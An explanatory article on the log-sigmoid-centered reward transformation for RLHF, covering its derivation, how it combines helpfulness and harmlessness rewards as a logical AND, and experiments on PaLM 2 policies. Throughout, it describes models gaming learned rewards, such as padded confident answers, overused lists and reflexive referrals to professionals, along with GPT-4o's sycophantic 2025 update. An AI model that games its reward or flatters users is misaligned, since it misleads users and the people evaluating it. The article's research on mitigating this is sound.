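# The log-sigmoid reward transformation for reducing reward hacking and combining rewards

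## Why would anyone transform a learned reward before training on it?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard procedure for training language models on human preferences, developers usually train the model to produce responses that get a high score, or reward, from a second network that has learned to score responses from examples of human judgment. Models trained this way learn to exploit flaws in the score, and there is no agreed way to combine scores for different qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) proposed the log-sigmoid transformation to address both problems. It puts the reward through a curve that flattens at the top, so a response that already scores well gains little by scoring higher.

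### From comparisons to a trained model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a white cotton shirt. Response A is "Wash it." Response B says to blot the stain, cover it with salt, rinse it in cold water, then wash the shirt as usual. Response C gives the same four steps but pads them out to three paragraphs in a confident tone.

RLHF begins with comparisons. Human raters read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a reward model on these choices. This is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it. The number is the score r(x, y) of response y to prompt x. To connect scores with choices, developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

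P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A, B and C score 0, 3 and 5, then raters should prefer B to A in σ(3), or about 95%, of comparisons, and C to B in σ(2), or about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). The difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one response to the other. This difference has no upper limit, because it keeps growing as the preference approaches certainty.

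Next comes the model that will do the talking. Developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on good example answers, and this supervised fine-tuned model (the SFT model, written π0) is the starting point for training on the reward. For any prompt it is a probability distribution over responses. Let π0 answer the wine question with A half the time, with B 40% of the time and with C 10% of the time. (A real model spreads its probability over vastly more responses than three.)

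The last step changes π0 into a new distribution π, the policy, by maximizing

E[u(x, y)] − γ·KL(π ‖ π0),

averaged over prompts, with the responses y drawn from π. Here u is the utility, which in ordinary RLHF is just the raw reward r. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the SFT model: it is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)). The weight γ sets the price of moving. Most developers have used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this, which samples responses, scores them, and shifts the policy in small steps toward the ones that score well. In practice, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain, they fold the penalty into the score and train on r minus γ times the log-ratio.

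One reason to penalize moving away from π0 is that the reward model was trained on text like the SFT model's and is most reliable on such text. Another reason applies even if the reward is perfect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, so the chatbot would answer the wine question with C, word for word, every time.

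Best-of-k also uses a reward model, but without training the policy. The SFT model produces k responses, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This too moves the output away from π0. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) computes the distance as log k − (k − 1)/k, which is about 1.8 for k = 16 and only about 10 for k = 60,000. Best-of-k therefore stays near the SFT model, but it needs more compute as k grows. Researchers like it for experiments because it separates the quality of the reward from the quirks of the training algorithm.

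### Differences in utility become ratios of probability

The penalized objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x)·exp(u(x, y)/γ).

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. If π* is defined by this formula, and Z(x) is the constant that makes its probabilities sum to one, the objective for a given prompt can be written as γ·log Z(x) − γ·KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and equals zero only when π equals π*. Korbak and colleagues read the result as an instance of Bayes' rule, in which the SFT model is the prior and exp(u/γ) is the evidence that updates it.

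The ideal policy multiplies the SFT model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's utility, so a given difference in utility between two responses multiplies their odds by the same factor. C scores 2 points more than B, so with γ = 1, training multiplies the odds of C against B by e², or about 7.4. The resulting probabilities are about 2% for A, 34% for B and 63% for C, which started at 10%. Doubling γ to 2 keeps the policy closer to the SFT model, with A at 14%, B at 51% and C at 35%.

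If C's score were 3.1 instead of 5 and the other scores stayed the same, C would still rank above B, and B above A. With γ = 1, however, B would now get about 75% of the probability and C about 21%. Any increasing function of the reward preserves the order of the responses, but nearly every such function leads to a different policy. Wang and colleagues therefore ask which function is the right one.

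The raw reward might seem the obvious answer, since the raters' choices determine the gaps between scores as well as their order. But those gaps measure how reliably raters prefer one response to another, which is a different thing from how much better it is. If C were B with a typing error removed, almost every rater who noticed would choose C, and the Bradley–Terry gap would be large although the benefit to the person with the stained shirt was close to nil. Ordinary RLHF treats the gap as a benefit anyway. (Best-of-k escapes the problem when there is only one reward. It depends on nothing but the ranking, so no increasing transformation can alter its choice.)

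### Reward hacking and unbounded scores

The trouble gets worse when the scores are wrong. In reward hacking, training raises the reward model's score by exploiting its errors, without making the responses better. Response C is a typical case. Lambert's examples include verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful, and odder behaviors such as repeating rare tokens that happen to raise the score. Wang and colleagues tracked two more habits in their own models, formatting answers as lists and telling the user to see a professional.

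Gao and colleagues measured this effect in a controlled experiment. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against these smaller reward models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. The gold score followed d(α − βd) for best-of-k and d(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants fitted to each setting. For best-of-k, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls with further optimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as this falling stretch, where measured reward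 increases and true reward strictly decreases.

The KL penalty did not solve this problem in experiments by Gao and colleagues, where it acted only like early stopping. A larger penalty halted the policy sooner, but at any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was no better than without a penalty. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

Rewards without an upper limit encourage hacking. In the exponential formula, one more point of reward multiplies a response's probability by the same factor whether the score rises from 0 to 1 or from 9 to 10, so the incentive to raise the score never weakens. Yet the reward model has seen the fewest examples at very high scores, where a scoring error is most likely to be mistaken for an excellent response.

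*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a policy can get arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL penalty while its true value is no higher than the SFT model's. The paper assumes that the reward is the true value plus a heavy-tailed error, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not exponentially rare. For any c, a policy can then give a tiny probability, c/t, to responses that score above some huge threshold t. This raises its average reward by roughly c or more, while the KL penalty shrinks toward zero as t grows. A bounded or light-tailed reward rules this out. When the researchers sampled scores from two open reward models, the distributions looked mostly light-tailed, so the extreme case is for now a concern for future rewards rather than present ones.

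Bounding the reward can reduce milder hacking. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports a test on Qwen3-8B with ARGS, a method that uses a reward to steer a model's choice of each token. Weak steering did no damage, even with an unbounded reward. Stronger steering raised the reward but pushed the share of responses that GPT-4 judged a win or a tie below 40%. Capping the per-token reward at 2 lowered the reward scores but prevented this drop. Because the experiment steered a fixed model rather than training one, it supports the general idea of a ceiling more than any particular formula for RLHF.

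### A scale with no zero

A curve that flattens at the top needs a point where the flattening starts, and a Bradley–Terry reward doesn't determine that point. The formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding 100 to the scores of A, B and C changes no predicted preference. The added amount can also differ between prompts, since r(x, y) and r(x, y) + C(x) fit the comparisons equally well for any function C of the prompt. A score of 3 on the wine question therefore can't be compared with a score of 3 on a question about tax law.

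Rafailov and colleagues prove that, in ordinary RLHF, adding a function of the prompt to the reward doesn't change the optimal policy. The extra term multiplies the weight of every response by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to one. Any nonlinear transformation of the reward breaks this cancellation. For example, a cap at 4 turns scores of 0, 3 and 5 into 0, 3 and 4. Scores of 100, 103 and 105 express the same preferences, but the cap turns them all into 4, so training would leave the SFT model unchanged.

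Before transforming a reward, one must decide what counts as a good score for each prompt. Wang and colleagues do this by subtracting a reference reward, r_ref(x), before applying the log-sigmoid, which gives u = log σ(r − r_ref).

### Adding up several rewards

Developers usually want more than one quality, so they may have one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The usual practice is to train on a weighted sum, w·r_help + (1 − w)·r_harm. Suppose one of C's extra paragraphs recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, which gives off toxic gas. C still scores 5 for helpfulness and B scores 3, while the harmlessness model gives C −0.5 and B 1. With equal weights, B's total is 2 and C's is 2.25. The dangerous answer gets the higher reward because its 2-point lead in helpfulness outweighs its 1.5-point deficit in harmlessness.

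Lowering w to 0.4 would fix this case, since B would then lead by 1.8 to 1.7. But with any fixed w strictly between 0 and 1, a large enough score on one quality still outweighs a failure on the other. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues also describe weighting component reward models as a separate difficulty from the errors in each model.

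Weighting has gone wrong in a commercial product too. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made the model GPT-4o flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. Among other changes, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had judged each change beneficial on its own, but it concluded that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It withdrew the update within days. Because several changes were made at once, the case does not isolate the effect of the new signal.

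Wang and colleagues want the combined reward to stand for "good on every property", so that a surplus on one property cannot make up for a failure on another. Their project began with this aim in *Reward Model Aggregation* (2023), a paper by Zihao Wang, Chirag Nagpal, Alexander D'Amour, Victor Veitch and Sanmi Koyejo for a NeurIPS workshop on instruction tuning. It combined rewards by logical operations and stressed the choice of reference values. Jonathan Berant and Jacob Eisenstein joined them for *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, a longer paper that put the transformation of a single reward first and derived the rule for combining rewards from it. It appeared as a preprint in February 2024 and then in the 2024 proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

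## How is the transformation derived, and why does adding transformed rewards act as a logical AND?

Wang and colleagues start by defining the goal of training as a model whose output looks like the SFT model's with the bad responses removed. They introduce a binary variable G, which equals 1 when response y is good for prompt x.

### From "good" to a utility

One could get such output with no training at all, by drawing responses from the SFT model, showing each to a judge and throwing away those the judge rejects. By Bayes' rule, the survivors have the distribution

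p(y|x, G = 1) ∝ π0(y|x)·p(G = 1|x, y).

Wang and colleagues add an exponent, which lets developers decide how strict the selection should be:

π_target(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x)·p(G = 1|x, y)^(1/γ).

With γ = 1, this is the filtered distribution. Setting γ to 1/2 squares the probability that a response is good, which has the same effect as keeping the response only if two independent judges both call it good. Setting γ to 0.1 has the same effect as requiring ten independent judges to agree.

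The policy that maximizes the penalized RLHF objective is proportional to π0·exp(u/γ). Since p^(1/γ) is the same thing as exp(log p/γ), this policy matches the target if

u(x, y) = log p(G = 1|x, y).

The right utility is therefore the log-probability that the response is good, and what remains is to get that probability out of a reward model. If raters had labeled single responses as good or bad, this would be easy. A network trained on such labels in the usual way outputs the log-odds that a response is good, the sigmoid turns log-odds back into a probability, and u would be log σ(r). A Bradley–Terry reward also yields log-odds, but only for one response beating another. Wang and colleagues therefore define "good" as a comparison. A response is good if a rater would prefer it to a reference response, y_ref(x), that the developers have picked for that prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model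 this happens with probability σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)). Writing r_ref(x) for the reference response's score gives

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

This is Theorem 1 of the paper, and the formula is called the log-sigmoid-centered (LSC) transformation. It also addresses the fact that Bradley–Terry rewards have no fixed zero. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt raises r_ref by the same amount, so the constant cancels when r_ref is subtracted.

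In the wine stain example, A, B and C score 0, 3 and 5. If B is the reference, A counts as good with probability σ(−3), about 5%, B with probability σ(0), or 50%, and C with probability σ(2), about 88%. Multiplying these by the SFT model's probabilities and rescaling gives a policy with A at 8%, B at 64% and C at 28% for γ = 1. With the raw reward, C was at 63%.

### A ceiling but no floor

The utility can also be written as −log(1 + e^(−(r − r_ref))). When r is far below r_ref, this is almost equal to r − r_ref, so the transformed reward behaves like the raw one. When r is far above r_ref, the utility approaches zero from below. The slope, or the utility gained per unit of additional reward, is σ(r_ref − r), which is the probability that the reference response would win the comparison.

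| Score minus reference | Probability of beating the reference | Utility u | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | −5.01 | 0.99 |
| −3 | 0.05 | −3.05 | 0.95 |
| −1 | 0.27 | −1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | −0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.993 | −0.007 | 0.007 |

Raising the score of a response that matches the reference can increase its transformed reward by at most 0.69. So with γ = 1, no response can get more than twice the boost of one that matches the reference. Lowering the score can reduce the transformed reward without limit.

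Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two responses that beat the reference with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999. Their raw scores differ by logit(0.999) − logit(0.99), or about 2.3, where the logit is the log-odds. With γ = 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second response against the first by about 10. With the transformed reward, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. Both responses are very good if the reference is good, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably distinguish between them.

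The two factors come from two ways of weighting a response. With γ = 1, the transformed reward weights each response by its probability p of beating the reference, while the raw reward weights it by the odds, p/(1 − p). For poor responses the two weights are nearly equal (a probability of 0.05 corresponds to odds of about 0.053). Near certainty they differ greatly, because the odds rise from 99 to 999 as the probability rises from 0.99 to 0.999.

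Because training averages the utility over all prompts, the flattening also shifts training toward prompts where the model scores poorly. Suppose a model answers tax questions 3 points above the reference and laundry questions 3 points below. A small improvement on the laundry questions then raises the average utility about twenty times as much as an equal improvement on the tax questions. With raw rewards, both would raise the average equally, and training could keep improving the tax answers while leaving the laundry answers poor. Wang and colleagues call this underfitting, and expect the transformation to reduce it along with reward hacking.

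They were not alone in objecting to the logit. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, study a whole family of objectives, each of which maximizes the average of some increasing function of the preference probability, minus a KL penalty. Ordinary RLHF belongs to the family, with the logit as its function. Their main example is a pair of responses where raters always prefer the first. The Bradley–Terry model can express this only with an infinite gap in reward, and the best policy then never produces the second response, however heavy the KL penalty. Small samples make this a practical matter: a response that people prefer 80% of the time may win every one of a handful of recorded comparisons. (They add that reward models in practice underfit such data, which makes standard RLHF more robust than the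 theory suggests.)

Their remedy is a function bounded on both sides, and they choose the probability itself. The logarithm of the probability is bounded only above, so a response that never beats the reference has a utility of minus infinity, and the policy drops it at any γ. This is correct under Wang and colleagues' definition of the goal, because a response with no chance of being good should be excluded. It is less desirable when the probability is zero because of a reward model's mistake. Preference As Reward (PAR), which Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) present in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, omits the logarithm and is therefore bounded both above and below.

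### Why the utilities add

When there are several properties, Wang and colleagues give each a yes/no variable, such as G₁ for helpful and G₂ for harmless. The goal is now the distribution of SFT responses that are good on every property. By the same argument as for a single reward, the right utility is the logarithm of p(all Gᵢ = 1|x, y).

Separate reward models don't supply this number. They give the probability that a response is helpful and the probability that it is harmless, while the probability of both also depends on how the two judgments go together. The paper therefore assumes that, for a given prompt and response, the judgment on each property is independent of the judgments on the others. The joint probability is then the product of the separate ones, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

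u(x, y) = Σᵢ log σ(rᵢ(x, y) − rᵢ,ref(x)).

By Theorem 2, adding the transformed rewards amounts to measuring how likely the response is to be good on every property.

The paper compares a balanced response, which beats the reference with probability 0.9 on each of two properties, with a lopsided one that has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw rewards have the same sum because the odds multiply to 81 for both responses (9 × 9 and 9/11 × 99). The probability of being good on both properties is 0.81 for the balanced response and about 0.45 for the lopsided one, so with γ = 1 the transformed sum favors the balanced response by a factor of about 1.8.

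The same thing happens in the wine stain example, where C recommends mixing bleach with ammonia. B scored 3 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, while C scored 5 and −0.5, so C had the higher equally weighted raw sum. With B's scores as the two references, the probability that B is good on both counts is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For C it is 0.88 × 0.18, or about 0.16, so B now ranks above C.

This happens because the transformed sum has a slope of 0.12 in helpfulness and 0.82 in harmlessness at C's scores. Training on responses like C therefore rewards a small gain in harmlessness about seven times as much as an equal gain in helpfulness. The transformed sum gives more weight to whichever property a response is failing on, while a fixed weighted sum uses the same weights for every response.

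However, the AND is only approximate. A response that is probably harmful loses a lot of utility, but it can still have the highest total if the other responses score badly enough on something else.

### Choosing the reference

The choice of r_ref determines where training falls between ordinary RLHF and no change from the SFT model. If r_ref is far higher than any score the model can reach, every response is on the straight part of the curve, where the transformation only subtracts a constant. Subtracting a constant doesn't change which policy is best, so the result is the same as ordinary RLHF. If r_ref is far too low, nearly every response counts as good, the utility is close to zero everywhere, and the policy stays at the SFT model.

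Wang and colleagues recommend a reference that represents a good response, that the model can attain, and that lies where the reward model still makes meaningful predictions. The last condition matters most for reward hacking, since the curve has to flatten before the scores become unreliable. A high quantile of the SFT model's scores on the prompt tends to meet all three conditions. For harmlessness, a canned refusal such as "I am unable to answer that question" is a simpler option, because a response that raters find at least as harmless as a refusal is harmless enough.

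When developers combine rewards, they can balance them by adjusting the references instead of adding weights. Lowering the reference for helpfulness makes helpfulness saturate sooner, after which the remaining gains come from harmlessness. Wang and colleagues see no clear meaning in weighting the transformed sum, but a weight of 2 does have a meaning, since it squares a property's probability, as if two judges had to approve. Unlike a reference, however, a weight doesn't set a level at which the property stops mattering.

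A badly chosen reference can undo the AND. If the helpfulness reference in the wine example is raised from 3 to 6 and the harmlessness reference stays at 1, both answers fall below the helpfulness reference. The curve is nearly straight there, so C's lead in helpfulness counts almost in full. B is good on both with probability 0.024 and C with probability 0.049, so C, the answer with the toxic gas, again scores higher. The theorem still holds, in the sense that C is more likely than B to beat both references, but the references poorly describe what anyone wanted.

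### Where independence fails

The assumption still allows helpful responses to be more dangerous on the whole, which they often are. It concerns only the uncertainty that remains once the prompt and response are fixed, which is mostly about how different raters would judge the response.

Suppose someone asks for the maximum safe dose of a sedative, and a response gives the exact figure. Half the raters imagine a nurse asking and find the response both helpful and harmless. The other half imagine someone in crisis and find it neither. Each property has a probability of 0.5, so the formula gives a probability of 0.25 that the response has both, but the true probability is 0.5. A vaguer response that scores 0.6 on each property, with independent judgments, gets 0.36. The sum of utilities therefore ranks the vaguer response first, although the exact one is more likely to be both helpful and harmless.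 The formula can also overestimate this probability. If half the raters find a blunt answer helpful but harmful, and the other half find it harmless but unhelpful, the formula still gives 0.25, but the true probability is zero.

The error from assuming independence depends on the probabilities. Two events with probability 0.9 each must occur together between 80% and 90% of the time, however they are related, so the product of 0.81 can't be far off. In Wang and colleagues' example, the balanced response's joint probability would be at least 0.8/0.45, or nearly 1.8, times the lopsided one's under any dependence. When the probabilities are near 0.5, the product can be badly wrong. Overlapping properties cause a related problem, because a developer who adds separate rewards for politeness and friendliness will count much of the same judgment twice.

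Even if the rewards are independent, one can question the AND. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2024), which shares three authors with Wang et al.'s paper, credits the transformation with stopping one reward from dominating, and also points out that its logical AND heavily penalizes a shortfall on any reward. Some prompts have no response that does well on every reward. If a user asks how to get past a neighbor's lock, a refusal might be harmless with probability 0.95 and helpful with probability 0.04, while full instructions might be harmless with probability 0.04 and helpful with probability 0.95. The two products are equal, because the AND gives both failures the same weight. Developers would have to express a judgment that one is worse through the references, for example by lowering the helpfulness reference on such prompts until a refusal passes.

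### What the theorems don't guarantee

Both theorems prove that a utility fits a stated goal, but they don't prove that reward hacking stops, because the goal is defined in terms of the learned reward. "Good" means that the reward model predicts a win over the reference. If the model overrates C for its confident padding, C counts as good with probability 0.88, and optimizing the theorem's utility means producing more of it. The ceiling limits what a policy can gain by exploiting errors above the reference. Below the reference, the slope is close to 1, so a trick that lifts a bad response to the reference raises the transformed reward nearly as much as the raw reward.

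The ceiling rules out the extreme case that Kwa and colleagues describe, but this depends on the curve acting on each response separately. They also consider a bounded function of the policy's average reward, which makes the problem worse when errors are heavy-tailed. A few extreme scores can then raise the average enough to bring the function near its ceiling, and every near-optimal policy is about as useful as the untrained model.

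With a single reward, the transformation makes no difference to best-of-k, which uses only the ranking. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) derives a training objective that imitates best-of-k and finds that it too is unaffected by any increasing transformation. A simplified version of this objective has the form of the penalized objective above, with u = log F and γ = 1/(k − 1), where F is the share of the SFT model's responses that score lower. Here u is again the log-probability of being good, with "good" now meaning a higher score than a random SFT response. With two or more rewards, however, transforming each one before adding can reorder the totals, as it did for B and C.

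A very weak KL penalty also makes the policy favor the top-scoring response again. The transformation makes C 1.76 times as likely as B to count as good, but the policy raises this ratio to the power 1/γ. At γ = 0.1 the ratio becomes about 290, and C gets almost 99% of the probability. Wang and colleagues trained with penalties this weak. A transformed reward moves the policy less at a given γ, so to reach the same KL distances on helpfulness they used γ between roughly 0.02 and 0.14, compared with 0.09 to 0.29 for the raw reward. At γ = 0.02, the factor between the responses with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999 is about 1.6 rather than 1.01. This is far smaller than the factor the raw reward would produce, but it still favors higher scores. For the limiting case of no KL penalty, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove in *Preference learning made easy* that every strictly increasing function of the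 preference probability has the same optimum if the Bradley–Terry model is correct.

The best transformation also depends on the goal. Balashankar and colleagues study which reward to train on when the deployed system will draw several responses and keep one. When it keeps the best of four, they calculate that the reward should be transformed by a function close to e^(10q), where q is the share of SFT responses that a response beats. This function gets steeper toward the top, whereas the log-sigmoid flattens, which makes sense because only the best draw reaches the user. When an attacker keeps the worst of four, they favor −e^(−10q), which puts nearly all the weight on the worst responses.

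Training can also fail to reach a correct target distribution. Korbak and colleagues treat choosing the target and approximating it as separate problems, either of which can fail on its own, and Zhang and Ranganath found that the approximation mattered more in practice. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with PPO on the logit, the logarithm and the plain value of the preference probability, at four penalty strengths and on two datasets. No function was consistently best, and the final training loss predicted the win rate better than the choice of function did. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with a Bradley–Terry reward model, the models trained on the logarithm won 34% to 49% of comparisons with the starting model across the four penalty strengths. On OpenAssistant, they won 55% to 63%. The reference was a random response from the starting model, whereas Wang and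 colleagues' rule is to use a good one, so the experiment tests the logarithm more than the full method.

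## What did the helpfulness and harmlessness experiments find?

Wang and colleagues tested the full method on small language models from 2023. They trained some policies on the raw reward and others on the transformed reward, then compared policies that had moved equally far from the SFT model. Those trained on the transformed reward did better at every distance, on helpfulness, harmlessness and the two combined. All the judges were language models.

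### Data, models and judges

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected the preference data. Crowdworkers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model that offered two replies at each turn. For the helpfulness set (44,000 comparisons), the workers asked for advice or help with a task and marked the more helpful reply. For the harmlessness set (42,000 comparisons), they tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the more harmful one. Wang and colleagues used half of each set to train reward models and the other half to train policies.

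Each reward model was a T5-base, an open Google model with 220 million parameters. The policy was PaLM-2-XXS, a small model in Google's PaLM 2 family. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on the preferred replies in the helpfulness set, and the resulting SFT model was the starting point for every experiment, including those on harmlessness. They ran PPO for 20,000 steps with 32 responses per step, or about 640,000 responses per run. They repeated this for six to fourteen values of γ with each reward.

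The transformed reward moves the policy less than the raw reward at a given γ, so Wang and colleagues chose γ for each to give similar KL distances. For harmlessness, γ ranged from about 0.03 to 0.29 with the transformed reward and from 0.20 to 0.47 with the raw one.

Wang and colleagues used two judges. The first was T5-XXL, a much larger reward model that they trained on the same preference data but never used to train a policy. A response won on helpfulness if T5-XXL scored it above the 85th percentile of the SFT model's responses, and on harmlessness if it scored above the 95th. The SFT model would therefore win about 15% of the time on helpfulness and 5% on harmlessness. They chose high thresholds to make differences between the methods visible.

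The second judge, a medium-sized PaLM 2 model, received a prompt with one response from the trained policy and one from the SFT model. It wrote a one-sentence comparison and then named the better response. Language models often favor whichever response comes first, so Wang and colleagues presented each pair in both orders, sampled eight judgments per order and took the majority. The SFT model would have a 50% win rate against itself.

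### Setting the references

For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues sampled refusals, variations of "I can't answer that", and used their scores as the reference. Bai and colleagues had already noted that such a reply is probably enough to score very well on provocative prompts. The reference score is therefore high, but a policy can reach it easily.

A refusal makes no sense as a standard of helpfulness. There the reference was the 85th percentile of the SFT model's scores on the prompt, so a response had to match roughly the best 15% of what the SFT model already produced. To estimate this, Wang and colleagues drew 64 responses to each prompt, scored them, and trained two models to predict the mean and standard deviation of the scores from the prompt alone. They assumed that the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, which gives

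r_ref(x) = r_mean(x) + s·r_std(x).

The constant s sets the percentile. A value of about 0.7 gives the 75th percentile and 1.04 gives the 85th, so developers can use the same two models to compute any reference they want.

The estimate can be far off when the scores are skewed. Suppose 90% of the responses to some prompt score 2 and the other 10% score −4. The mean is 1.4 and the standard deviation is 1.8, so the formula puts the 85th percentile at about 3.3, but the true value is 2, which is also the highest score. Every response then falls below the reference, where the curve is steepest, and the transformation does little to discourage the policy from chasing higher scores.

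The combined experiments used different references, partly because a policy that has to satisfy two rewards is less likely to saturate either of them early.

| Experiment | Reference during training | What counts as a win |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, PPO | Estimated 85th percentile of SFT scores | T5-XXL: above the SFT 85th percentile. PaLM 2: preferred to an SFT response |
| Harmlessness, PPO | Variations of "I can't answer that" | T5-XXL: above the SFT 95th percentile. PaLM 2: preferred to an SFT response |
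| Both, best-of-k | Estimated SFT median for each property | T5-XXL: above the SFT median on both |
| Both, PPO | Estimated 75th percentile for helpfulness, median for harmlessness | T5-XXL: above the SFT median on both |

### One reward at a time

With a single reward, policies trained on the transformed reward had higher win rates than those trained on the raw reward at every KL distance. Both judges showed this result for helpfulness and for harmlessness.

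These win rates favor the transformation to some extent. A response that improves from the 90th to the 99th percentile of helpfulness doesn't raise the win rate on the T5-XXL test, because it had already won. The raw reward still credits that improvement, while the transformed reward directs training toward responses that haven't yet reached the baseline. For helpfulness, the test baseline was at the same percentile as the training reference. Wang and colleagues partly address this concern by repeating the comparison with other baselines, including the SFT median, the 75th percentile and a random SFT response, with consistent results. All of these tests measure how often responses win but not by how much, so they can't show whether the raw-reward policies produced more responses of exceptional quality.

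Wang and colleagues also compared the reward distributions of policies at a KL of about 18 for helpfulness and about 7 for harmlessness, scoring the responses with the T5-base models used in training. The transformed reward produced fewer very low scores and fewer very high ones, and the same pattern appeared at other KL values. The researchers interpreted the drop in low scores as less underfitting and the drop in high scores as less reward hacking. The first interpretation is straightforward, but the second needs more support, because a reward that levels off at high scores should produce fewer of them whether or not the responses deserved them.

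Wang and colleagues also grouped responses by their T5-base score and checked how T5-XXL scored the responses in each group. If T5-base gives a response a high score and T5-XXL doesn't, the policy has probably found an error in the smaller model. This overoptimization was milder with the transformed reward, most clearly among the responses T5-base scored highest, where the flattening of the curve should have the greatest effect.

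### Lists and professional help

Wang and colleagues also counted how often replies showed two habits that reward models are known to favor. The first was using lists. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), a study by an overlapping team with nearly the same setup, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues had found lists in about 8% of the replies in the helpfulness data, with similar shares among preferred and rejected replies. After training on a learned reward, the share rose to roughly 50% for several policies. The second habit was telling the user to consult a professional. Bai and colleagues had seen early versions of their own models recommend therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

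Wang and colleagues examined a policy trained on the raw harmlessness reward to a KL of about 14, by which point it gave similar answers to very different questions. They automatically sorted its responses by topic and found one dominant theme, "you should talk to [profession]." To measure this habit, they counted every response that contained one of seven words: therapist, professional, doctor, psychologist, counselor, lawyer or police. To measure the use of lists, they searched for responses formatted as lists.

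The raw-reward policies relied heavily on both habits, and the transformed reward reduced them substantially. The result for lists is notable because Eisenstein and colleagues had failed to remove this habit by training several reward models and combining their scores. They hoped the models would make different mistakes, but all the models scored lists higher. The transformed reward has a ceiling, so the policy gains little from adding a list to a response that is already good, even when every reward model rewards lists.

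Both counts are crude because they include appropriate uses, such as a list in a recipe or "doctor" in an answer about chest pain. The choice of what to count is also biased, since Wang and colleagues took both habits from policies trained on raw rewards. If the transformed reward encouraged some other habit, it wouldn't show up in either count. The T5-XXL and PaLM 2 win rates make it less likely that the policy replaced one habit with another, but they don't rule it out.

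### Both rewards together

The combined experiments compared the sum of the two transformed rewards with the usual weighted sum of raw rewards. For the weighted sum, Wang and colleagues tried weights on helpfulness from 0.1 to 0.9, although their list of PPO settings contains only 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. They reported the weight that did best on their own test, which was 0.5 for best-of-k and 0.6 for PPO. A response won on this test if T5-XXL scored it above the SFT median for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The SFT model would win 25% of the time if the two scores were independent, but Wang and colleagues found that they are negatively correlated, so its actual win rate should be lower.

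The transformed sum won more often than the best weighted sum with both best-of-k and PPO. For best-of-k, Wang and colleagues tried values of k up to 191, which corresponds to a KL distance of at most 4.3 from the SFT model by the usual formula. For PPO, the advantage appeared at small KL distances and grew much larger at large ones, where the weighted sum's performance declined.

Wang and colleagues argue that the gain for best-of-k and lightly trained policies should come mainly from the logical AND, because these policies stay close to the SFT model and have little opportunity to exploit the reward. Farther from the SFT model, they say, the weighted sum also suffers from reward hacking, which would account for much of the wider gap.

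The best-of-k result supports the first half of this explanation well. With one reward, transforming the scores can't change which response best-of-k selects, so any improvement with two rewards must come from how they combine. Part of that improvement may still come from protection against errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found that even best-of-k, with k no higher than 64, picks responses that other reward models rate considerably lower. An extreme score on one property adds less to a transformed sum, and such scores are more likely to be mistaken. The experiment can't separate this benefit from that of requiring both properties.

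The distribution of scores is consistent with the AND interpretation. Both at k = 191 and at a KL of about 14 with PPO, the transformed sum often produced responses with similar helpfulness and harmlessness scores, while the weighted sum more often produced responses with one score far above the other.

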